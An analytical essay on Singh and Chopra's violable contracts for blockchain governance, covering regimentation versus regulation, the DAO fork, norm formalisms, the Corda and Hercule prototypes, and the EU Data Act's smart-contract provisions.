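# Singh and Chopra on violable contracts and the governance of autonomous parties

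## Preventing an action and holding someone to account for it

A violable contract, as the computer scientists Munindar P. Singh and Amit K. Chopra use the term, is an agreement that a computer can interpret and that the parties can still break. They present the idea in *Computational Governance and Violable Contracts for Blockchain Applications* (2020), an article in the magazine *Computer*. An earlier version appeared as a preprint, *Violable Contracts and Governance for Blockchain Applications* (2018). They offer such contracts as a replacement for smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically and leave nobody the option of breaching it.

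When the article appeared, Singh was a professor at North Carolina State University, and Chopra, who had earned a doctorate there, was a senior lecturer at Lancaster University. Both work on sociotechnical systems. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh describes such a system as a microsociety whose autonomous members interact with and about technical objects, and he uses "governance" to mean its administration by those members. Examples include an online marketplace and a hospital with its staff, patients and record systems.

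### Principals, agents and norms

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Regulated MAS*, a 2013 chapter that Singh and Chopra wrote with Noriega and two other researchers. (MAS stands for multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs or people interact.) They discuss whom a rule binds when software does the buying and selling. In commerce, programs represent people, and the people bear the consequences, whereas in a virtual world every program could act on its own behalf and answer to that world's rules. They compare the commercial case to a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing. If the filing breaks the rules, the owner answers for it, unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy.

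The owner in this comparison is a principal, meaning a person or organisation that acts on its own decisions and is accountable for them. An agent is software that acts for a principal. It may be able to work without detailed guidance, but the principal is still accountable for what it does. The agents in these papers can be any kind of software; Singh and Chopra discuss agents built on language models only in later work. The marketplace program that connects the agents keeps records and has no standing of its own.

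Somebody therefore has to know which principal each agent acts for. In a small village everyone knows everyone, while eBay issues accounts. Without those accounts, there would be no legitimate basis for deciding who had kept or broken a rule.

In the course slides *Norms and Organizations*, Singh (2025) uses "norm" to mean a rule of encounter that the participants have agreed to, and more exactly a legitimate expectation that one party holds of another. This differs from ordinary English, where the word often means whatever most people do. A norm in Singh's sense is directed, meaning that one party is accountable to the other, who has standing to complain. The 2013 chapter accordingly leaves out private resolutions, such as never misleading one's friends, and mere conventions, such as greeting everyone at the start of a meeting. Singh's slide ends with the condition that a norm "Must be violable!"

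### Regimentation and regulation

That condition depends on a distinction between two ways of making a rule hold. Under regimentation, as Noriega and colleagues define it, the system forces or prevents certain actions, so participants cannot violate the rule. Under regulation, participants can violate the rule, and those who comply do so by choice. The chapter credits the distinction, in this technical setting, to a 1993 chapter by the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot.

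Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, quotes Jones and Sergot's general position that law, computer systems and many kinds of organisation are all sets of interacting agents, human or computer, whose behaviour one can usefully regard as governed by norms. In a related paper, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) used the library regulations of Imperial College to argue that one needs deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, whenever one has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. If a library could make it impossible for books to become overdue, it would not need to make that distinction about late returns.

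Noriega and colleagues make the same point by comparison with physics. They reason that a constraint an agent could not violate would look less like a norm and more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. Agents don't choose whether to obey a physical law, so they never have to explain a failure to comply with one.

There is a mathematical version of this. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, picture a system as a collection of states with actions leading from one to another, and write a norm as a formula:

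*pre* → [*a*] *viol*

In any state where the condition *pre* holds, doing action *a* leads to a state labeled *viol*, for violation. Singh and Chopra's running example is a robot arm that stacks blocks and is not supposed to move a block that has another on top of it. In their small model, the forbidden move gives the arm a payoff of 1 and the permitted move gives it 0, so an arm that maximizes its payoff breaks the rule.

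Regimentation deletes the forbidden move from the model. If *R* is the set of all pairs of states (*w*, *w′*) such that action *a* leads from *w* to *w′*, the regimented system has

*R′* = *R* − {(*w*, *w′*) : *pre* holds at *w* and *viol* holds at *w′*}

and no instance of *a* now ends in a violation. Enforcement, which is their word for roughly what Noriega and colleagues call regulation, keeps the move and changes what it is worth. A penalty greater than 1 would do it here. Grossi and colleagues add an observation that bears out the comparison with physics. The standard blocks world of AI research, in which an arm just cannot move a covered block, is exactly what their version turns into after regimentation. Someone who had only ever seen the standard version would take the rule for a fact about robot arms.

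The distinction is still in use, but the labels vary. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) divides norm enforcement into "regimented" and "regulated" kinds. In *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues use "regulation" for the whole field and "regiment" and "enforce" for the two methods within it.

Regulation takes more work than regimentation. Someone first has to notice the violation, and Noriega and colleagues point out that this is much harder for prohibitions than for obligations, because a party that has done what it owed has every reason to prove it, whereas catching a forbidden act may require monitoring everywhere. Someone then has to decide whether the party is to blame, since it can break a norm without being guilty of anything. The response may compensate the injured party or punish the offender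 to discourage a repeat. If the offender ignores that too, a further norm may apply, and when no norms remain, the dispute passes to the organisation around the system. In *SoK*, an undated set of slides, Singh says that regimentation needs an infrastructure that can prevent violations and fits a closed system, while regulation needs a society that can correct them and fits an open one.

### The account and the cheque

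Which method is available depends partly on where the event takes place. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, whose software can guarantee that an account never goes below zero but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

Suppose the balance is £100 and the customer writes a plumber a cheque for £150. When the cheque arrives, the program that keeps the ledger can refuse to pay it, so the balance stays at £100 and the rule about the account holds. But the customer wrote the cheque by hand and the plumber accepted it, and the bank's code could not have prevented either action. The customer still owes the plumber the money, and the bank, the plumber or a court can respond only after the event.

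The account balance is endogenous because it exists inside the technical system, as a representation that the software can change directly. Writing the cheque is exogenous because it happens in the outside world. According to the chapter, a designer can regiment what is endogenous but can only regulate what is exogenous. The chapter therefore rules out regimentation for trade in general, since nobody can prevent a seller from failing to ship goods that the buyer has paid for. Grossi and colleagues give a similar example, the norm that borrowers return library books within two weeks.

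Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since a locked door can prevent a physical act. Noriega and colleagues could reply that the system's boundary is a modelling choice. They place goods and vehicles in the world but let a designer count the services that handle them as part of the system, and a door with a computer-controlled lock could be included on the same terms. But if "endogenous" covers whatever software can control, the claim that software can control the endogenous is true by definition. The claim still makes a good practical point, because moving the boundary outward leaves something else beyond it. A debit card that checks the balance at the till eliminates the bad cheque, but the customer can still eat a restaurant meal before finding that the card will not pay for it.

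Nor does being able to regiment an event settle whether one should. Singh's 2025 slides take a rule from car insurance: a mechanic who orders a replacement part costing more than $500 must first get the insurer's approval. The order goes through a computer, so the event is endogenous and both methods are open. A regimented system disables the order until the approval arrives. A regulated one records a commitment, which is a norm by which one party owes another a result if a stated condition is met:

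C(Mechanic, Insurer, price(item) > 500, getApproval(item) precedes order(item))

The first two places name who owes and who is owed, the third gives the condition, and the fourth gives the result, which here is that approval comes before the order. A mechanic who urgently needs the part can order it anyway, and the insurer can then ask why. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, lists two drawbacks of regimentation that match the examples of the cheque and the car part. Hard constraints cannot always be built, and where they can, they leave no room for exceptional cases, such as a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency.

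Regimentation is conceptually simpler than enforcement. Grossi and colleagues note that policymakers often favour it because the people under a rule make mistakes, and that it is often assumed to make a system more predictable. They reply that policymakers also make mistakes, and have to write rules without knowing every circumstance in which the rules will apply. They say most people prefer enforcement, but qualify this with "at least, when the legal system is reliable."

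A system can combine both methods, and the 2013 chapter gives examples. It describes eBay and PayPal as largely fixed workflows, plus some norms that users can break. Its most detailed example is Green Open Innovation, a prototype platform where firms and individuals look for partners in sustainable business. The software regiments how members post and take up a "challenge" and the procedure for contesting an agreement. Members can break the contracts they then sign, and the platform provides automated dispute resolution and human mediators for when they do. In a personal statement at the end of the chapter, Pablo Noriega calls regimentation unavoidable for some basics, including the shared vocabulary and the elementary moves.

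The chapter gives designers no formula for the balance. It treats flexibility as a reason to let participants govern themselves and, somewhat surprisingly, lists accountability among the considerations that may favour regimentation. Singh's 2025 slides instead present accountability as a benefit of regulation.

### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a record of events that many computers keep jointly, without a central bookkeeper. The computers group events into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the previous one, a short code computed from that block's contents. Altering an old entry changes its block's hash, so the next block no longer matches. To succeed, an attacker would have to get the network to accept an entire substitute chain, which requires controlling a large share of its computing power. Parties who do not trust one another can therefore all accept the same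 record of what happened and in what order.

In Bitcoin, the first blockchain, a coin exists only as entries in the record, so the record can guarantee that nobody spends the same coin twice. Singh and Chopra call Bitcoin endogenous, and for that reason atypical. Most applications involve events outside the record, such as surgical equipment failing or a patient denying having received adequate information before consenting to treatment.

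Smart contracts are older than blockchains. The standard example, which Singh and Chopra credit to Nick Szabo in the preprint, is the vending machine. It releases a product only when the buyer inserts coins, so the buyer cannot take the product and pay later, and the seller cannot take the money and then decide not to sell. On a blockchain, the creator of a smart contract signs a program and places it in the shared record, where other parties can inspect it. The program runs whenever incoming data meet its conditions. Bitcoin transactions are rudimentary smart contracts, since Bitcoin's language permits little beyond checking signatures. Ethereum, a later blockchain, accepts programs in a general-purpose language.

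Smart contracts are therefore a form of regimentation, and they meet both parts of the 2013 definition, because the program forces payments that are due and prevents those that are not. But the program controls only what happens on the record. When a can gets stuck in the vending machine, the buyer has to call the number on the front and take it up with the owner.

The preprint traces the shortcomings of blockchain to "an over-regimented way of organizing computation." The printed article drops the word "over-regimented" but keeps the point. In it, Singh and Chopra write that smart contracts automate processing and so take control away from the participants, and that nobody can override a smart contract once it has been launched. A table comparing kinds of contract lists the principals' control over a smart contract as "None" and its standard of correctness as "Whatever executes". By that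 standard, no run of the program can be a breach, including the one that let an attacker take about $50 million from an investment fund called the DAO in 2016.

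## The argument against contracts that cannot be broken

### The DAO and the split of Ethereum

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was a venture fund that existed as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to finance. In June 2016 an attacker noticed that the contract paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the investor's balance. The attacker repeated the withdrawal request before the balance was reduced and took ether worth about $50 million.

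Each of those payments followed the code exactly, but many Ethereum users called them theft. A large share of those users agreed to switch to a version of the blockchain in which the attacker no longer had the money. The rest kept using the original, and both versions have existed ever since.

This split, or fork, moved the DAO's ether into a contract from which investors could withdraw their share, and it left unrelated transactions alone. Singh and Chopra mistakenly describe it as a return to a block from before the attack, which would have thrown out legitimate transactions along with the attacker's. They accept that this may have been worth it for something as small as the DAO, but they doubt it would be fair to throw out an hour of a whole country's commerce to save the same $50 million. The fork could avoid this trade-off because the DAO's own rules kept the attacker from spending the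 ether for several weeks. If the attacker had already spent it, undoing the theft would have meant taking money from whoever had received it, and the trade-off would have been real.

Nothing in the DAO's program provided for the fork that rescued it. People argued about what to do, and enough of them agreed to run different software. A minority could not have done it. Singh and Chopra call the response social, and they object that it was improvised, that nobody could check it against any agreed rule, and that it undermined the permanence that people use blockchains for. In their view, every decentralised system rests on social decisions of this kind. Its designers can leave those decisions hidden and ad hoc, or they can write down in advance who may decide what, in a form that a computer can work with.

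### Two explanations of what went wrong

In the 2018 preprint, Singh and Chopra attributed the flaw to the impossibility of proving a program correct when it is written in a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation. This overstates a real result. No single procedure can decide, for every program in such a language, whether it does what it should, but people do prove particular programs correct. If this were the only problem, a simpler language or a better proof would fix it, and a DAO that had been proved correct would have been fine.

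By 2020 Singh and Chopra blamed an architecture that "confuses verifiability with inviolability." A contract is verifiable if one can tell from a public record of events whether the parties kept it, and inviolable if nobody can break it. The builders of smart contracts made breach impossible to assure that parties would keep their agreements. But that leaves nothing to verify, because the only standard is what the program does. By then they also held that even a correct DAO would have been unsatisfactory, since nobody could have understood or changed its behaviour.

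The second explanation is better because it also covers programs that work as intended. The first still appears in the 2020 article, in the warning that a powerful contract language on a permanent record "poses a huge risk."

### Lack of control, understanding and social meaning

Singh and Chopra make three criticisms of smart contracts. One, lack of control, rests on their definition of decentralisation as participants' independence in what they believe and what they do. A blockchain preserves independence of belief, because participants have to agree only on which shared events took place. But a smart contract takes away independence of action, because a party never gets to decide whether to perform.

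Lack of understanding arises because a smart contract is a procedure, and readers have to work out what it would do in each situation before they know what the agreement is. The DAO's investors could have inspected its code, but few of them could have seen the flaw. If the programmer has misunderstood what the parties wanted, nobody can correct the mistake without altering a record that is supposed to be unalterable. Singh and Chopra want a language that is less expressive than a programming language and uses terms close to the parties' own.

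The charge that smart contracts lack social meaning concerns everything that happens outside the record. When something goes wrong there, people turn to contracts and laws to settle who owes what. A smart contract cannot represent any of this. It can record that a payment went out, but not that someone was entitled to it or had a fair complaint about it.

### The holiday apartment

The 2020 article has an example, absent from the preprint, of an agency that rents apartments to tourists. The contract forbids guests to smoke, to leave the windows open during the day, or to have anyone else stay overnight except children under 12. No blockchain can prevent any of these things, and physical enforcement would be impractical or risky. But the agency can install smoke detectors, window sensors and face recognition, and a computer can compare their output with the contract.

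Suppose a guest's deep fryer sets off the smoke detector. The computed result is a violation, although nobody has smoked. On another night, the parents are taken to hospital and hire a babysitter to stay with their young children. This time the computed result is accurate, since an extra adult did stay overnight, but the parents were still right to do it. Before anyone pays a penalty, someone has to seek better evidence in the first case and judge what mattered more in the second.

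A smart contract that held the guests' deposit and paid it to the agency at the first alarm would skip that question. One connected to the front door could do more harm by keeping the babysitter out.

The example also shows that monitoring can intrude on privacy, since it involves using face recognition on people on holiday. Singh and Chopra say at the outset that they mostly set confidentiality aside.

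### The argument in premises

The argument can be put in this form:

1. The parties to an agreement are autonomous. Each decides for itself what to do, and nobody is in charge of them all.
2. An agreement respects their autonomy only if each party remains able to break it.
3. Nobody can override a smart contract once it is running.
4. Contracts contain mistakes, cover events outside the blockchain and meet circumstances that their authors did not foresee, so a party will sometimes have good reason to break one.
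5. When an agreement fails, people have to put it right, and they will do so either by improvising or by rules they have set out beforehand.

Autonomous parties should therefore use contracts that they can break. Anyone should be able to compute from a shared record whether a party has breached the contract, and the contract should have explicit rules for what happens next.

The premise about autonomy mostly sets the scope of the argument. It fits companies trading with one another, but not two departments of one company, whose director can tell both what to do.

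The apartment and DAO examples support the premise about mistakes and unforeseen circumstances well. The argument is weaker on events outside the blockchain. Bitcoin is less of an exception than Singh and Chopra suggest, because much of what people do with smart contracts today, such as swapping one digital token for another, also takes place entirely on the blockchain. It is harder to think of a good reason for one side of such a swap to take the other's token and keep its own.

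### Binding oneself

The most doubtful premise is that autonomy requires the ability to break an agreement. People often choose to limit what they can do later. A saver locks money away until retirement, and a new seller that nobody trusts may gladly put up a deposit it cannot take back. Stopping them would reduce their autonomy. Singh and Chopra do not answer this objection, and the "None" in their table leaves out the control that the parties exercised when they signed.

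Singh and Chopra could partly answer this objection with their other charges. Binding oneself is an exercise of autonomy only if one knows what one is binding oneself to, and a person can know that much more easily about a savings lock than about the DAO. Ordinary contract law also lets two parties release each other when both want to end a contract, while a smart contract with no exit holds them to it even if neither still wants it. So the objection defends simple, well-understood commitments, especially those that one party makes for its own purposes. It is a much weaker defense of complicated agreements between several parties.

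### Strangers who have no court to turn to

Another defence of automatic execution is that it protects people who can't practically sue each other. Suppose two people in different countries want to exchange tokens worth $200. Neither knows the other's name, and a lawsuit would cost far more than the tokens are worth. A smart contract can carry out both transfers or neither. If either person could break the agreement, whoever transferred first would run a serious risk of getting nothing in return.

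Singh and Chopra partly answer this in the preprint, arguing that parties who would otherwise avoid each other will do business if they know that cheats face sanctions. The blockchain would show the violation, the injured party could file a complaint, and the organisation around the contract would act on it. They also point out that serious business is often not between strangers. A pharmaceutical company would not buy its ingredients from an unknown supplier, and the law requires doctors to check who is receiving a patient's data.

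This works in a marketplace that knows who its members are and can expel them. It doesn't work for the two people with the tokens, because a cheat nobody can identify can come back the next day under another name, so the smart contract is better for them.

But the protection covers only what is on the record. If one of them were selling a camera, the program could hold the payment until someone reported that the camera had arrived, but the protection would then depend on whether that report was true.

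### Pause and upgrade functions

The premise that nobody can override a smart contract does not hold for every smart contract. A programmer can include a function that lets a chosen account freeze the contract, or one that holds a disputed payment until an arbitrator signs. The programmer can also make the contract replaceable by having users send requests to a proxy, which stores the address of a second contract and forwards every request to it. To change the rules, whoever controls the proxy publishes a new second contract and changes the stored address. This leaves the existing code on the blockchain unchanged, but the same request can then have a different result.

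*A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined all of the roughly 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022. It found that 14.2 percent were proxies and that 32.2 percent of the proxies allowed upgrades. The other proxies forward requests to a fixed address. Upgradeable proxies therefore made up about 4.6 percent of all contracts, or about 2.3 million.

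In the 4.6 percent figure, an abandoned experiment counts the same as a contract holding a fortune. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that people use proxies more actively than other contracts, and that this use was highest when their data ended. They counted only proxies, so contracts with just a pause or arbitration function would add to the total. The share of important contracts that somebody can override is therefore probably well above 4.6 percent, though the study doesn't give a figure for it.

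Singh and Chopra do not discuss such functions in either version. Their argument still holds in a different form, because it matters who can override the contract. *UPC Sentinel* (2025), a follow-up from the same research group, cites earlier work that found that a single account or a wallet requiring several signatures controlled many upgradeable contracts. An upgrade key gives its holder power over everyone else, but it does not let an ordinary party break a term and explain why, as the parents in the apartment did. The objection also weakens the case for automatic execution, since strangers who rely on a contract believing nobody can interfere with it are mistaken if somebody holds the key.

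### Whether people have to put it right

The DAO case supports the premise that people have to repair a failed agreement, but it is one dramatic case, and it doesn't show that rules set beforehand would have worked better. Suppose the fund had been a compact, Singh and Chopra's name for their own violable contract, and its terms had limited each investor to withdrawing their own share. A computer could have flagged the withdrawals as violations, but the ether would still have been gone, and the violator would have been an anonymous account. Someone would still have needed the power to take the money back.

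Singh and Chopra's design still enforces some rules automatically, through a smart contract that checks incoming events and rejects invalid ones. They say that one could in principle drop this check and leave people to handle every discrepancy, but that this would not be effective for many practical applications. Their conclusion therefore applies to agreements between parties. They still want software to prevent what it can in the record on which those agreements depend.

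### Legal scholars and the EU Data Act

Several legal scholars had criticised smart contracts on similar grounds in 2017, including three whom Singh and Chopra do not cite. Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell, in *Contracts Ex Machina*, argue that contract law mainly serves to settle grievances after the event, so a technology that guarantees performance beforehand cannot replace it. Jeremy Sklaroff, in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, argues on economic grounds that vague wording and discretion over enforcement save the parties money, because they do not have to foresee everything.

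Karen Levy's *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* describes how people actually use contracts. They include terms that no court would enforce, leave others vague on purpose, and often choose not to enforce the ones they could. A landlord may let a good tenant pay late, for example. Singh and Chopra leave room for this leniency, since the injured party decides whether to complain. Deliberate vagueness is more of a problem for them, because a computer can only work out whether someone has broken a term if the term is exact. Their contracts share this weakness with the ones they criticise.

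EU law already requires some smart contracts to include a way to stop them. Article 36 of the *Data Act* (2023) covers those that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to *Chapter VIII*, an online copy of the text from the law firm Hannes Snellman, the article binds the vendor of the application or, if there is none, whoever deploys such contracts for others as a business. The contract must resist errors and manipulation, control access, and include a mechanism for ending or interrupting transactions. According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, it must also archive the data and code and match the terms of the underlying agreement. The article would not have covered The DAO, because it pooled money and did not share data.

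The Act's explanatory recitals, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, add that interruption and termination imply the consent of both parties, and that ordinary contract and consumer law still applies. Stopping a contract by consent is different from breaking it. Under a rule like this, the parents on their way to hospital would need the agency's agreement before calling the babysitter, whereas a violable contract would let them call her first and explain in the morning.

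The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delete Article 36, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) quotes the Commission's reasons: there are no agreed technical standards, terms such as "robustness" are unclear, and the stopping mechanism is "potentially incompatible" with public blockchains that nobody can alter. Like Singh and Chopra, the Commission sees a conflict between permanent records and the ability to intervene, but it would resolve it by dropping the requirement. Brando Benifei, who drafted the committee's opinion, wants to keep the article as a minimum safeguard.

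In June, the member states' draft position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept the deletion. The governments agreed their final position in October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament still has to agree. Its own talks have paused because of a dispute within the largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Article 36 remains in force until the two institutions adopt a change.

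## How a violable contract is written, checked and remedied

Singh and Chopra describe a compact as "a specification of correct behavior". The parties store it on the blockchain, but no computer carries it out. They decide for themselves whether to ship or pay, and their devices report what happened. The compact is the standard for judging those events.

Two programs still run automatically. The input checker could, for example, reject a payment with an invalid signature. A state evaluator uses the recorded events to determine whether the parties have kept the compact. It reports the result to them but cannot add events, so it cannot move money in response to a breach. The checker must not reject every event that breaks a norm, because that would bring back regimentation. Singh and Chopra therefore want the procedure for recording events to allow every norm to reach each of its possible states,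 including violation.

### The four kinds of norm

Every norm in a compact has an accountable party, a party with standing, and an organisation that provides the norm's setting and can settle disputes. Each norm also has an antecedent, the condition that brings it into force, and a consequent, the condition that concludes it.

The notation comes from an older language, which Chopra and Singh illustrated in *Custard* (2016) with an online "health vault" where patients keep their medical data.

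| Kind of norm | Accountable party | Party with standing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Whoever makes the promise | Whoever receives it | The vault promises a patient to authorise a health coach within a day of the patient's consent |
| Prohibition | Whoever must not act | Whoever forbids the act | The vault forbids the coach to forward the data |
| Authorization | Whoever gives access | Whoever receives it | The vault gives the coach access to the data |
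| Power | Whoever confers it | Whoever holds it | The overseeing authority lets the patient grant access by filling in a form |

In an authorization, the party that gives access is accountable, because a coach with permission can complain if the vault blocks the data. A power, unlike an authorization, changes norms. When the patient fills in the form, the vault owes the patient something it did not owe before.

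In Custard, only commitments and prohibitions can be violated. Chopra and Singh assume that access controls enforce every authorization, and they reason that nobody can violate a power because a party uses one just by filling in the form. This is hard to reconcile with Singh's condition that a norm must be violable, and access controls do fail. In *Hercule* (2021), a later system for computing the state of norms, Christie, Chopra and Singh count an authorization as violated if wrong settings keep the authorized party out. This rule is better because a doctor who is authorized to open a patient's file but cannot do so has a complaint, whatever the designer assumed.

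### A discount quote

The main example in the 2020 article is a sale between Meryl, a seller at an arts fair, and Custer, a buyer. Under a commitment called DiscountQuote, Meryl quotes a price. If Custer orders and pays at least 90 percent of the full price within ten minutes of the quote, Meryl must ship the goods within five days of payment.

Suppose that at noon on Monday Meryl quotes $10 each for 100 items. The full price is $1,000, so $900 is enough.

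| State | Condition | In this sale |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Meryl gives the quote | Monday at 12:00 |
| Detached | The order and a large enough payment arrive in time | Custer orders and pays $900 at 12:08 |
| Expired | They do not arrive in time | Custer pays at 12:15, or pays only $850 |
| Discharged | Meryl ships in time | The goods leave on Thursday |
| Violated | The commitment is detached and Meryl does not ship in time | Nothing has left by 12:08 on Saturday |

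"Detached" means that the promise no longer depends on anything Custer does. If *c* is the event that creates a commitment, *r* the event that detaches it and *u* the event that discharges it, each with its deadline, Custard defines the last three states as

expired = *c* except *r*

discharged = (*c* and *u*) or (*r* and *u*)

violated = (*c* and *r*) except *u*

The definition of "discharged" covers a seller who ships before the buyer has paid. "Except" means that the event on its right has failed to happen within the time allowed, so the evaluator cannot report a violation until that time has passed. If it reported one on Wednesday because no shipment was on record, it would have to retract the report if the goods left on time on Thursday. Chopra and Singh prove that their definitions have a property they call stability, which means that once the evaluator has found a violation, it finds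 the same violation at every later time.

A violation is an event, so other norms can refer to it. In a commitment called Compensation, the marketplace promises the buyer a full refund within two days if the seller violates DiscountQuote. Custer should have the $900 back by 12:08 on the following Monday. The marketplace decides for itself whether to pay, and it can fail to do so, just as Meryl failed to ship.

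Neither of the two norms makes Meryl repay the marketplace. And because a violation is permanent, the marketplace still owes the refund if Meryl ships a day late, so Custer could end up with both the goods and the money. A working compact would need further norms for these cases. But even without them, the marketplace could withhold the refund and explain why, whereas a smart contract with the same gap would have paid it.

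### The nurse and the cardiologist

The article's other main example is a hospital's prohibition on nurses copying a patient's data to anyone outside the patient's care team. The prohibition begins when the hospital employs a nurse and takes effect when the nurse opens the patient's record.

During an emergency, a nurse named Bob sends a patient's data to a cardiologist, Alice. The patient, Charlie, cannot give consent. The evaluator reports a violation, which activates the medical system's commitment to Charlie to investigate within 30 days. The medical system is the organisation within which the hospital works. The investigators may clear Bob and reward him for saving Charlie's life, or they may penalise him.

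In the preprint, Singh and Chopra had the hospital investigate. Giving the job to the wider medical system is an improvement, because the hospital employs Bob and issued the prohibition. The commitment also entitles Charlie to demand an investigation, which the prohibition alone does not, since it makes Bob answerable only to the hospital. But any recorded investigation discharges the commitment, so the evaluator cannot distinguish a careful investigation from a careless one.

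The example has a flaw that bears on the whole approach. Singh and Chopra's prose describes a ban on sharing data without the patient's consent, but their formal norm tests only whether the recipient belongs to the care team. The evaluator would therefore report a violation even if Charlie had agreed to send the data to an outside specialist, and would report none if Alice belonged to the team but Charlie had refused.

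Hercule contains a similar mistake. Christie and colleagues write that a healthcare provider breaks its promise if it does not store a visiting patient's data. In their formal version, the promise takes effect only once the doctor has recorded something, so a doctor who writes nothing down causes no violation. Both mistakes would be easy to correct. But specialists made them in norms only a few lines long, so a readable language doesn't guarantee that a contract means what its authors intended.

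### Ricardian contracts

That weakens a contrast Singh and Chopra draw with Ricardian contracts, an earlier kind of digital contract. They object that a Ricardian contract joins a text for people to code for computers and so creates two competing standards, while a compact has one standard that both can use. The nurse's case shows how a second standard can come back, because people will go by the English description while the evaluator applies the formal norm.

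The objection also does not fit the original design. Grigg, in *The Ricardian Contract*, proposed a single signed text file for issuing bonds and currencies online. People can read the file, and programs can search it for values such as the number of decimal places in a currency. Each transaction record includes a hash of the file, so the issuer cannot quietly change the terms later. Grigg called this "the rule of one contract". Two standards can compete only if somebody attaches a separate program to carry out the terms.

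Grigg's programs read the parameters, but a person still has to work out from the legal clauses whether the issuer has broken a promise. An evaluator can compute that from a compact, though its result would not be final in law. According to *On the intersection of Ricardian and Smart Contracts*, neither the document nor the code is precisely the contract, which is the parties' agreement. A court decides what they agreed after looking at all the evidence. If Bob and the hospital had both understood the rule to be about consent, a court could follow that understanding and disregard the care-team test.

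### The Corda prototype

Singh and Chopra built a small prototype on R3 Corda, a blockchain platform on which each business runs its own database and a transaction updates the databases of the parties entitled to see it. *Supplementary Material* describes a test with one buyer, one seller and one commitment. If the buyer paid the asking price within two days of an offer, the seller had to deliver within two days of the payment.

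On 10 March 2019 the seller offered a piece of art for 30 and a scooter for 1,000, with no currency given. The buyer paid for both the next day. The art arrived on 12 March and the scooter on 18 March, five days late. A compiler had turned the commitment into five database queries, one for each state a commitment can be in. The queries returned two created commitments, two detached, none expired, one discharged (the art) and one violated (the scooter). The violation query dated the breach to 13 March, when the deadline passed.

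The prototype shows that a computer can derive the right verdict from a short norm. It included no organisation, refund or sanction, and the buyer and seller were scripts that made no decisions, so it does not show whether real traders would accept such a contract. It also does not show that the approach would work at scale. The query for violations took 4.75 seconds on a database of six business events, while each of the other queries took less than half a second. That is a single timing, and Singh and Chopra do not explain it.

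### What Hercule added

Hercule addresses speed and runs on Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain for approved members that stores documents instead of the tables Custard needs. Hercule keeps all the events of one dealing in one document and turns each state of a norm into a test on that document. For example, Hercule treats the promise to store a patient's data as violated if the document contains a visit and a doctor's record but no storage event.

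Christie and colleagues ran these tests on a laptop with 200,000 randomly generated histories. The laptop computed about 3,000 norm states a second, while an earlier study had put the maximum for a Fabric network at about 400 transactions a second. They conclude that Hercule is fast enough for practical use. At those rates, the laptop could compute about seven norm states per transaction. A compact of several norms could need all seven, although more computers could share the work. The experiment used only the database, not a running Fabric network.

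On most smart contract platforms, every computer in the network runs every contract, but with Hercule only a party that wants to know a norm's state has to compute it. Because Hercule keeps events separate from their interpretation, the parties can correct a badly written norm and apply the new version to old events without splitting the blockchain. The hospital could add the missing test for consent this way.

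The same feature would let someone retroactively turn a permitted act into a violation. Christie and colleagues suggest keeping successive versions of the norms on the blockchain, possibly with a rule that all parties must approve a change, but they did not build this. Hercule also cannot combine information from different documents, so it cannot count how many patients a hospital has let down. Christie and colleagues left enforcement out of the system, and an outside arbiter makes the final decision about a violation.

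### False and missing records

An evaluator that works perfectly still gives a wrong answer if the recorded events are false. In the discount example, a recorded shipment ends Meryl's obligation, and Singh and Chopra presume that Meryl or a business partner would bring about that event. If Meryl reports a shipment that never took place, the evaluator marks the commitment as discharged, and the marketplace owes Custer nothing. A rule that only Custer can confirm the shipment would prevent this, but then Custer could take the goods, deny receiving them and claim the refund. Confirmation from a courier would be more reliable, provided neither Meryl nor Custer can bribe the courier.

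A missing record counts against the accountable party if the norm is a commitment, but protects that party if it is a prohibition. Meryl appears to be in breach of her commitment if she shipped the goods and nobody reported it. If Bob had read Charlie's test results to a friend over the phone, there would have been no copying event and so no violation of the prohibition.

Late records are also a problem, because the proof of stability relies on the record being complete up to the deadline. Suppose the goods leave on Friday but the courier's report reaches the blockchain on Sunday. If the report is dated Sunday, Meryl remains permanently in violation even though she shipped on time. If it is dated Friday, the violation disappears, which stability is meant to rule out.

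Singh and Chopra propose letting an organisation specify what counts as evidence. Hospitals, for example, have tumour boards to decide whether a tumour is benign. If a norm depends on that, the compact can treat the board's statement as final, and the blockchain does not have to establish the fact. The apartment agency could likewise accept an inspector's report, instead of a smoke alarm, as proof of smoking.

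This is a good way to decide whose judgment counts, and it makes somebody answerable for a mistake. But the board can still be wrong, and the process costs money, so it would be impractical to have an inspector watch every parcel being packed.

Identity checks can stop a stranger from posing as the courier, but the real courier can still lie. In an earlier version of Hercule, each agent could keep its own records, so an agent that lied would deceive only itself. Christie, Chopra and Singh note in *Hercule* that agents who share one service must either be honest or face access controls that stop them from using false identities.

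### Who governs the organisation

In the Compensation norm, the marketplace owes the refund and would also settle any dispute about it. If it refuses to pay, Custer has to complain to the marketplace itself. Charlie has the same difficulty if the medical system never investigates.

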